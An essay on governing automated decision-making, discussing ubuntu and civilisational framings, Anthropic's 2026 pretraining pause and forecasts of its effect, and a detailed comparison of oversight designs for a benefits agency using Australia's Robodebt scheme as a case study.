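Other traditions start from a different idea of a person. Sabelo Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) draws on ubuntu, a family of ideas from southern Africa often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". Mhlambi argues that Western thought has tended to equate personhood with rationality, which made it easy to rank people by their supposed rationality and to imagine machines in their place. In ubuntu, people become fully human through how they treat one another. An automated system can therefore be morally wrong if it damages relationships or if its designers shut communities out of the design, even if every decision is accurate.

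Mhlambi and the pope would agree on much, including the danger of concentrated power, but they might disagree about who has to be involved. In the encyclical, the pope asks people to bring a well-formed conscience to their decisions about technology. Mhlambi wants the communities a system affects, especially marginalised ones, to help shape it. Critics of ubuntu worry that its emphasis on community can be used to silence people who don't fit in, so ubuntu too needs a place for dissent.

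Governments also use civilisational language, often for more practical purposes. In March 2023 China's leader, Xi Jinping, launched the Global Civilization Initiative, which calls on countries to respect the diversity of civilisations and not to impose their own values or models on others. That is a fair complaint about AI if a handful of American companies decide what is acceptable for users everywhere. But China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public in the country to uphold "core socialist values". The government defends diversity between civilisations while restricting it at home. Chinese Christians and liberals also belong to Chinese civilisation, but they have no say in what the government declares that civilisation's values to be.

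Anyone who claims to speak for a civilisation could face a version of the tracking test, which asks whether their account of its values would change if many of its members came to disagree. The Catholic Church does change, but slowly and from the top. Ubuntu has no official spokesperson, so no one can silence dissenters by decree or sign an agreement on its behalf. A government that imprisons its critics fails the test. What it says about AI may still be right, but its claim to speak for a civilisation gives its position no extra weight.

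### What institutions could do

Under this frame, it matters whether human influence is shrinking. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, how much money AI spends without supervision, and how much of what people read and watch comes from other people. They also propose using the complexity of laws as a sign of whether humans can still understand them. That measure would need care, because people have written incomprehensible tax codes without AI.

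These figures measure how much AI does, which is only an indirect sign of how much influence people still have. A more direct measure would be the delay between a lasting change in public opinion and the corresponding change in policy. If the average delay grew from six years to fifteen, something would be wrong, although the cause might be a deadlocked parliament rather than AI.

Reversibility rules would require a ministry to be able to take back any task it hands to AI. As a condition of handing over the task, it would have to keep some staff who can do the work, store its records in a form they can read, and sign only contracts that let it leave the supplier. It might also run one office without AI for a week each year. The teacher-training college in 2070 would have survived under such a rule. These rules would be expensive, though. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve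 mostly as stopgaps, and warn that the more value people have to give up under a restriction, the harder they will try to get around it.

Some countries have created bodies to defend people who cannot vote yet. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but cannot overturn decisions. Israel's parliament set up a similar commission in 2001 and let it lapse after a single five-year term. Hungary created an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, then reduced the post to a deputy's a few years later. These offices are easy to abolish because the people they protect cannot object. Their record suggests they need a guaranteed term and budget before they take on monitoring AI as well.

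None of these institutions can do much if AI develops faster than they can act. Several proposals would therefore limit the pace of development, and one company recently tried limiting its own.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and no incident had forced the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the models to projects such as alignment. Two months earlier, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down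 so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

Anthropic's voluntary pause is a good test of how far a single company can steer the field, since Anthropic is one of its leaders. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress. In the group's model, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or less than half a day for each week of the pause, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic continued its other research.

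Amodei, by contrast, calls the six-week delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Both views can be right, since six weeks may erase much of Anthropic's lead while hardly changing when the world gets dangerous AI. Any company that wants to slow the field by pausing would therefore give up a lot and achieve little, which helps to explain why so few have tried.

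The forecast also covers only part of the pause's purpose. If Anthropic uses the time to make its next model harder to steal, the world is somewhat safer even if the pause delays nothing. Anthropic's control over its own conduct has some value, but it did not change the direction of the field.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the effect of these waits. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might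 gain an extra year or two. The estimates come from one model and are very uncertain, but that model would have to be badly wrong for a 60-day wait to cause so long a delay.

Critics wanted a far greater slowdown than Amodei proposed. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) corrected the lower speed from 50 to 85. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects to the larger strategy of competing at the front to set a good example, because it also spurs competitors to go faster.

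Amodei puts the American companies' lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a joint pause could last roughly that long before they were overtaken. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and concludes that it probably requires an agreement with China. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

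This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues predicted. The people with the most direct influence over AI can see the problem and say so in public, but individually they still can't do much about it. This doesn't show that they would fail if they acted together, since nobody has tried that yet. The public also had no part in Anthropic's decision, and no voter could have stopped the company if it had chosen to speed up instead.

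### What a court could enforce

Human oversight and deliberative authority would have missed all of this. No reviewer is assigned to the pace of AI development, and an official who weighs each case carefully has no say in whether her profession survives. The civilisational frame covers these questions but gives hardly anyone a right they can use. For example, a citizen of 2070 who wants human teachers has no one to sue, whereas the cleaner can appeal against a stopped payment.

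Climate law suggests that this could change. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court ruled on a complaint by a group of mostly young people against the federal climate act. The act allowed such high emissions until 2030 that later governments would have had to impose drastic restrictions. The court held that this violated the complainants' future freedom, and ordered parliament to set out how emissions would fall after 2030. Parliament went further and moved its climate neutrality target from 2050 to 2045.

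The judges were protecting people's ability to make choices later, which is close to what this frame asks for. They could do so because scientists had estimated how much more carbon dioxide the world could emit, which let the court compare the act with Germany's share. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much human influence a country can give up before it loses the ability to reverse course. Until someone does, reversibility rules are probably the easiest part of the frame to enforce, because a judge can at least ask whether the ministry ran its office by hand last year.

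## One benefits agency designed under each frame

A ministry that runs its office by hand for one week a year still needs someone to check the software during the other 51 weeks and someone to decide what it looks for. Suppose the benefits minister asks for three complete designs, each built around one frame, and compares them on the same workload. The software proposes 400 benefit stops a day. The law leaves a real choice in 20 of these, as it did for the family in December, and the other 380 depend only on what the claimant earned.

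### Three offices

In the oversight office, a reviewer checks every proposed stop. The deliberative office lets software apply rules that parliament has debated, and its officials decide only the 20 cases with a real choice. The civilisational office may let software decide all 400, as long as the agency could stop using the software or change what the software is for.

| | Human oversight | Deliberative authority | Civilisational orientation |
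|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds which power | The minister sets the purpose, reviewers can reject a stop, and a safety team can suspend the software | Parliament sets purposes and limits after a citizens' assembly advises it, and officials decide reserved cases | Parliament sets conditions for using software, and a standing body outside the ministry tests whether the agency could manage without it |
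| Staff and time | 13 reviewers, 15 minutes a case, plus the safety team | 8 officials, 3 hours a case, and 40 citizens for four weekends | 4 officials who assess 20 claimants a day by hand, and a few inspectors |
| What the agency records | What each reviewer saw, for how long, and why they agreed | The arguments for each rule and the reasons for each reserved decision | Hand assessments next to the software's results, and how long each change of purpose took |
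| How a claimant gets redress | A second reviewer can restore the money the same day | A tribunal tests the decision, and a petition can reopen a rule | No personal remedy, but a court can order the agency to keep its hand assessors |
| What counts as success | Fewer wrongful stops, with few sound ones overturned | Reasons that hold up against objections, and rules that change when the arguments do | The agency can carry out a new purpose within, say, a year |
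| How it could fail unnoticed | Reviewers check every case against a bad rule | Parliament and the assembly debate a false description of the system | The yearly test becomes a drill on easy cases |

The staff figures are based on a 7.5-hour working day and 1.5 hours to assess one claimant from payslips. The assembly takes little time by comparison. Forty people serving eight days each contribute 320 days of work, about a year and a half of one official's time. The resulting rule may govern a hundred thousand stops a year, but the assembly's members never open a claimant's file.

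The first office is best for the cleaner, because somebody looks at her payslips before her money stops. In the second, software stops the payment and she has to appeal. The third helps her only if her case is among the twenty assessed by hand that day. The office does these assessments to keep a few people in practice and to show how far the software's results differ from theirs, so the assessors must not see the software's answer first.

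The three offices also learn about their failures at different speeds. The oversight office can measure its reviewers' performance within a month by giving them invented test cases. The civilisational office may wait a year for its next test. Nobody has a good way to measure whether a ministry's reasons are improving.

### How Robodebt made debts

Australia ran a similar office without any of the three designs. Its Robodebt scheme, an automated system for recovering overpaid benefits, operated from July 2015 to November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of its findings.

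Before the scheme, the Department of Human Services compared tax records with what claimants had declared and picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, required the employer to give exact pay details. In September 2016 the department began to send 20,000 letters a week telling people to go online and explain the difference between the two records. If people didn't reply, or confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

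For example, a hypothetical waiter earns $1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job, goes on benefits and truthfully declares no income. His employer reports $20,800 for the year, which the software averages to $800 for each of the 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the software calculates that the state overpaid him by $350 in each of the 13 fortnights when he had no work. It demands $4,550, although he owes nothing. Under the real scheme, he could also have faced a 10 per cent penalty.

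The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so that help reached them when they needed it. Averaging was accurate only for people with steady wages, and many claimants had casual or seasonal jobs. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. They could use old payslips to show that a debt was wrong, but the department's website had told claimants to keep payslips for only six months, and the scheme went back about five years.

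According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Some people went without food, and some killed themselves. The government has since promised refunds and withdrawn the debts. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement that includes $475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the budget package that contained the scheme to save $1.7 billion.

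Robodebt used no machine learning. The Royal Commission described it as "a system of business rules" that stayed in place until people changed it, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) argues that the algorithm was so simple that its harms were entirely predictable. The case therefore provides little evidence about opaque models, and a similar system would probably fall outside the EU's AI Act.

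### Who had raised the alarm

People inside and outside the government warned about averaging at every stage:

- In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law.
- In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, began writing to her supervisor about averaged debts, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. A year later she warned colleagues that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers", as quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*.
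- In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister about the false debts.
- In July 2017 a data manager at the tax office told the department to agree to an urgent meeting or "cease and desist", according to The New Daily's *ATO passive in providing robodebt data* (2022).
- In August 2018 outside solicitors sent a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging. Nobody put it into final form or acted on it.

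Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, also set aside debts because an average doesn't prove what a person earned in a particular fortnight. The department followed the tribunal's directions in each of those cases but continued to average other people's income.

### Which design would have stopped it

Reviewers in an oversight office could have protected many people, but only if they had checked people's actual fortnightly earnings. Spending 15 minutes on each of 20,000 letters a week would have taken 5,000 hours, the weekly work of about 133 full-time officials. If those officials had asked for payslips, as compliance officers used to, they would have cleared the waiter. But if they had been told to confirm that the software followed the department's rules, they would have approved his debt, because $20,800 divided by 26 is $800.

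The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, made roughly this mistake. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported many technical faults but accepted that the department's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was sound.

Even correct tribunal decisions in single cases could leave the rule in place. Claimants won, but the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so the next claimant couldn't cite them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read an important 2017 decision against the scheme. A safety team that collected these decisions would have found the pattern quickly. The Royal Commission recommended publishing significant decisions and bringing them to senior officials' attention.

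The deliberative design had the best chance of stopping the scheme before it began. Social Services had said that averaging would need new legislation. A minister would have had to ask parliament to change what people had been entitled to years earlier, and the Royal Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition. Instead, the paper that went to cabinet left out averaging and falsely said that the way income was assessed would stay the same, so elected ministers deliberated about a different scheme. They would have learned more from one page about somebody like the waiter than they did from the savings estimate.

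Public deliberation makes it harder to hide a rule, but it can't guarantee that the public will reject a bad one. Parliament might still have passed the law. The Royal Commission called hostility to people on welfare "easy populism" and found it on both sides of politics. The debts would then have been lawful, and the waiter would still have had to repay money he had needed and had been entitled to.

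The civilisational design would have done the least. Australia never lost the ability to change course, and the government abandoned averaging in November 2019. Hand assessors would have noticed the false debts within days, since about 15 of any 20 early online cases picked at random rested on averages. But their finding would only have added to the many warnings the department already had.

They might also have missed a rule that everyone took for granted. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) describes a Federal Court decision against income apportionment, another unlawful way of calculating what claimants had earned. The government has to recalculate more than $4 billion in debts, some decades old. Staff assessing claims by hand would probably have learned the same method from their colleagues, so a standing body would also need lawyers who compare old rules with the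 statute.

None of the three designs forces anyone to act on a warning about the rule itself. The law already required the head of Social Services to have due regard to tribunal decisions, but the scheme continued. An automatic trigger would be stronger. For example, after three tribunal decisions against a rule on the same ground, the agency would have to suspend the rule or appeal within a month. The trigger should also count debts that the agency drops once someone sues. In 2019, when a claimant challenged averaging in the Federal Court, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling.

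### A fault in one file, and a loss over twenty years

Some of Robodebt's faults affected only certain files. The software sometimes failed to match an employer's name in two records and counted the same wages twice. Suppose this happens in one cook's file at the benefits office. A reviewer who opens the file will probably notice two identical amounts under similar employer names. In the deliberative office, software stops the cook's payments even though the rule it applies is sound. In the civilisational office, if assessors working by hand see about 5,000 of 100,000 claimants in a year, the cook has a 5 per cent chance of being one of them.

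Human oversight is the best frame for such mistakes, provided the person who finds one can correct it. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) says that reviewers of some newer automated assessments in Australia can only order another assessment, which is also automated. Under that rule, the cook would get the same decision again if the software still couldn't match the employer's two names.

The ranking reverses if, over twenty years, the last officials who can assess a claim by hand retire. In the oversight office, reviewers now agree with the software 99.5 per cent of the time, up from 95 per cent. The manager concludes that the software has improved, which may be true. Test cases would show whether reviewers still catch planted errors, but not whether they can work out an entitlement from payslips, which is harder than spotting an error on a screen.

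The deliberative office discovers the limits of its control when it tries to change something. Parliament votes to search for people who claim less than they are entitled to, and the agency replies that only its supplier can do this, in three years and at a price the supplier sets. The officials who decide the reserved cases are still good at judging hardship, but they have relied on the software for income figures for so long that they can no longer check them.

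Only the civilisational office gets a warning in time that its staff are losing the skill to decide cases by hand. If its assessors needed an hour and a half per claimant in the first year and need four hours in the tenth, the standing body can tell parliament while there is still someone to train new staff. Deciding all 400 proposed stops by hand, at an hour and a half each, would take 600 hours a day, or eighty officials, so four assessors could not run the office alone. When Robodebt's online system failed, the department had to bring in many temporary workers to deal with enquiries, and they needed someone to train them. The Royal Commission suggested an internal college for staff and periods of front-line work for senior officials.

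### Where the frames conflict

Suppose the safety team discovers on a Monday that the software counts early paydays twice, and wants to switch off the rule the same day. Under the deliberative design, the rule belongs to parliament, which may need six months to hear the arguments. At Robodebt's pace, the agency would send another 520,000 letters in that time. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, warn that review can also slow urgent decisions, and want the amount of oversight to match the risk.

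It would help to separate the power to pause a rule from the power to change it. The safety team could pause a rule at once if it had evidence of a fault, and parliament would have ninety days to amend the rule, drop it or order it back into use. Without the requirement of a fault, reviewers who merely disliked a policy could keep pausing it. The arrangement works well in a benefits office, where claimants still get their money during a pause, but it would be riskier in a hospital whose patients depend on the software for a diagnosis.

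Majorities can also object to long-run safeguards. A regional assembly might want to dismiss the four assessors who process claims by hand and spend their salaries on home visits to disabled claimants, who need help now. The standing body would answer that a later assembly could not then change what the software does. Both positions have merit, so the law could protect only a minimum safeguard, requiring every region to be able to assess claims without software but letting the assembly share a team of assessors with neighbouring regions.

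The problem is harder when the majority wants something cruel. In 2015 the social services minister promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", presumably expecting voters to like it. A body that watches only for dependence would have no reason to object, so claimants would need courts and rights that a majority can't easily remove.

Expert reviewers and lay citizens may disagree about the same evidence. If the assembly wants an official to speak to every claimant before any payments stop, the reviewers could reply that in Robodebt's 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact. At that rate, 240 of the 400 daily payment stops would have to wait. The assembly could reasonably answer that waiting is better than mistakenly stopping money someone needs for rent.

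Besides deciding which harm is worse, citizens may be able to help the experts estimate the contact rate, which depends partly on how an agency contacts people. Robodebt's designers deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters, and many letters went to old addresses. Someone who has lived on benefits might think of this sooner than a statistician would, but a random group of forty may include few such people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended consulting welfare advocates and front-line staff when the government designs new programmes, and the assembly should hear from both before it hears the experts' figures.

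### Putting the layers together

Since each design misses something, the minister might combine them:

1. Parliament, advised by an assembly, sets the software's purpose, the number of wrongful stops it will tolerate and the list of reserved decisions.
2. Officials decide the 20 reserved cases and give written reasons.
3. Reviewers check the other 380, and a safety team looks for patterns and can pause a rule.
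4. A standing body runs the hand assessments, tests whether the agency could change course, and reports to parliament.

Santoro's "guardrails" could connect the first layer to the software. Governments would set them before using a system, to limit its objectives, its data and what it may do alone, and to specify when it must pause. Legislatures would set the basic limits, agencies would turn them into working rules, and suppliers would have to show that they meet these rules before winning a contract. If parliament banned stops in December, for instance, the supplier would have to show that the software cannot propose one. Santoro also distinguishes administrative errors, such as bad data, from political ones, such as a trade-off that no elected body authorised. In the combined office, reviewers could correct administrative errors but would have to send political ones back to parliament.

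The weakest part of the design is how it sorts cases. Payroll records rarely show hardship, so the December family might get only a fifteen-minute check of their income. Claimants and reviewers should therefore each be able to move a case to the reserved list.

The combined office needs 8 officials for reserved cases, 13 reviewers and 4 hand assessors. A safety team and inspectors bring the total to about 30 people, at roughly twice the cost of review alone. Without software the agency would need 80, so it still keeps more than half of the saving, but the minister will probably have promised the treasury all of it. The expected savings from Robodebt depended on keeping officials out of the process. A department under the same pressure would be tempted to cut the hand assessors first, because nobody would notice for years.

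An agency could save money by applying all four layers only to risky systems. Kandikatla and Radeljić would keep people in command or in the loop where the risk is high, and on the loop, monitoring the system, where it is low. The annual increase in everyone's payments, for example, would not need an assembly. But whoever rates the risk has a great deal of power. Robodebt's sponsors described it as a better way to match data, with no change to how the department assessed income, so on that description it might have been rated low-risk. Someone outside the agency should rate the risk, after seeing a few worked cases.

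### How responsibility could slip between the layers

More layers also make it easier to shift blame. If the combined office wrongly stopped payments for a year, each group might have a partly true excuse. Parliament could say that it had relied on the agency's figures, the reviewers that they had applied parliament's rule, and the standing body that its job was to watch for dependence.

Something similar happened after Robodebt. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but found little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later heard 115 witnesses, obtained more than 958,000 documents and found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

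The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In both cases, one institution depended on another for information. One official intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015 while officials were preparing the cabinet proposal, and another misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC referred neither to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

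The agency cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved work on the proposal. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that he was entitled to rely on his department's advice, and criticises a system in which ministers can escape responsibility by saying "I was not advised". Letting ministers rely on advice is hard to avoid, since they can't check everything. But it also rewards them for not asking questions, and a design with four layers would increase the number of people they could avoid questioning.

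To put the tracing condition into practice, the combined office could give each rule a named owner, one senior official who understands it and signs the description that goes to parliament. Tribunal decisions, reviewers' reports and assessments done by hand would all go to the owner, who would have to answer them in writing within a month. To avoid becoming the person everyone else blames, the owner would also need the power to suspend the rule and protection from a minister who wants the savings.

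The government accepted the Royal Commission's recommendations in full or in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The anti-corruption agency says the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman are now in place. The New Daily's 2026 article reports that nothing has changed on two others, which called for a common legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The body would examine fairness, bias and ease of use, so the government would have to widen its task to include watching for dependence.

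A minister who receives one official paper that raises a legal doubt and a later one that omits it should also have to ask why, and put the answer on file. In February 2015 Morrison signed a document which said that the scheme would need new legislation, but by early March the draft proposal for cabinet said that it would not.
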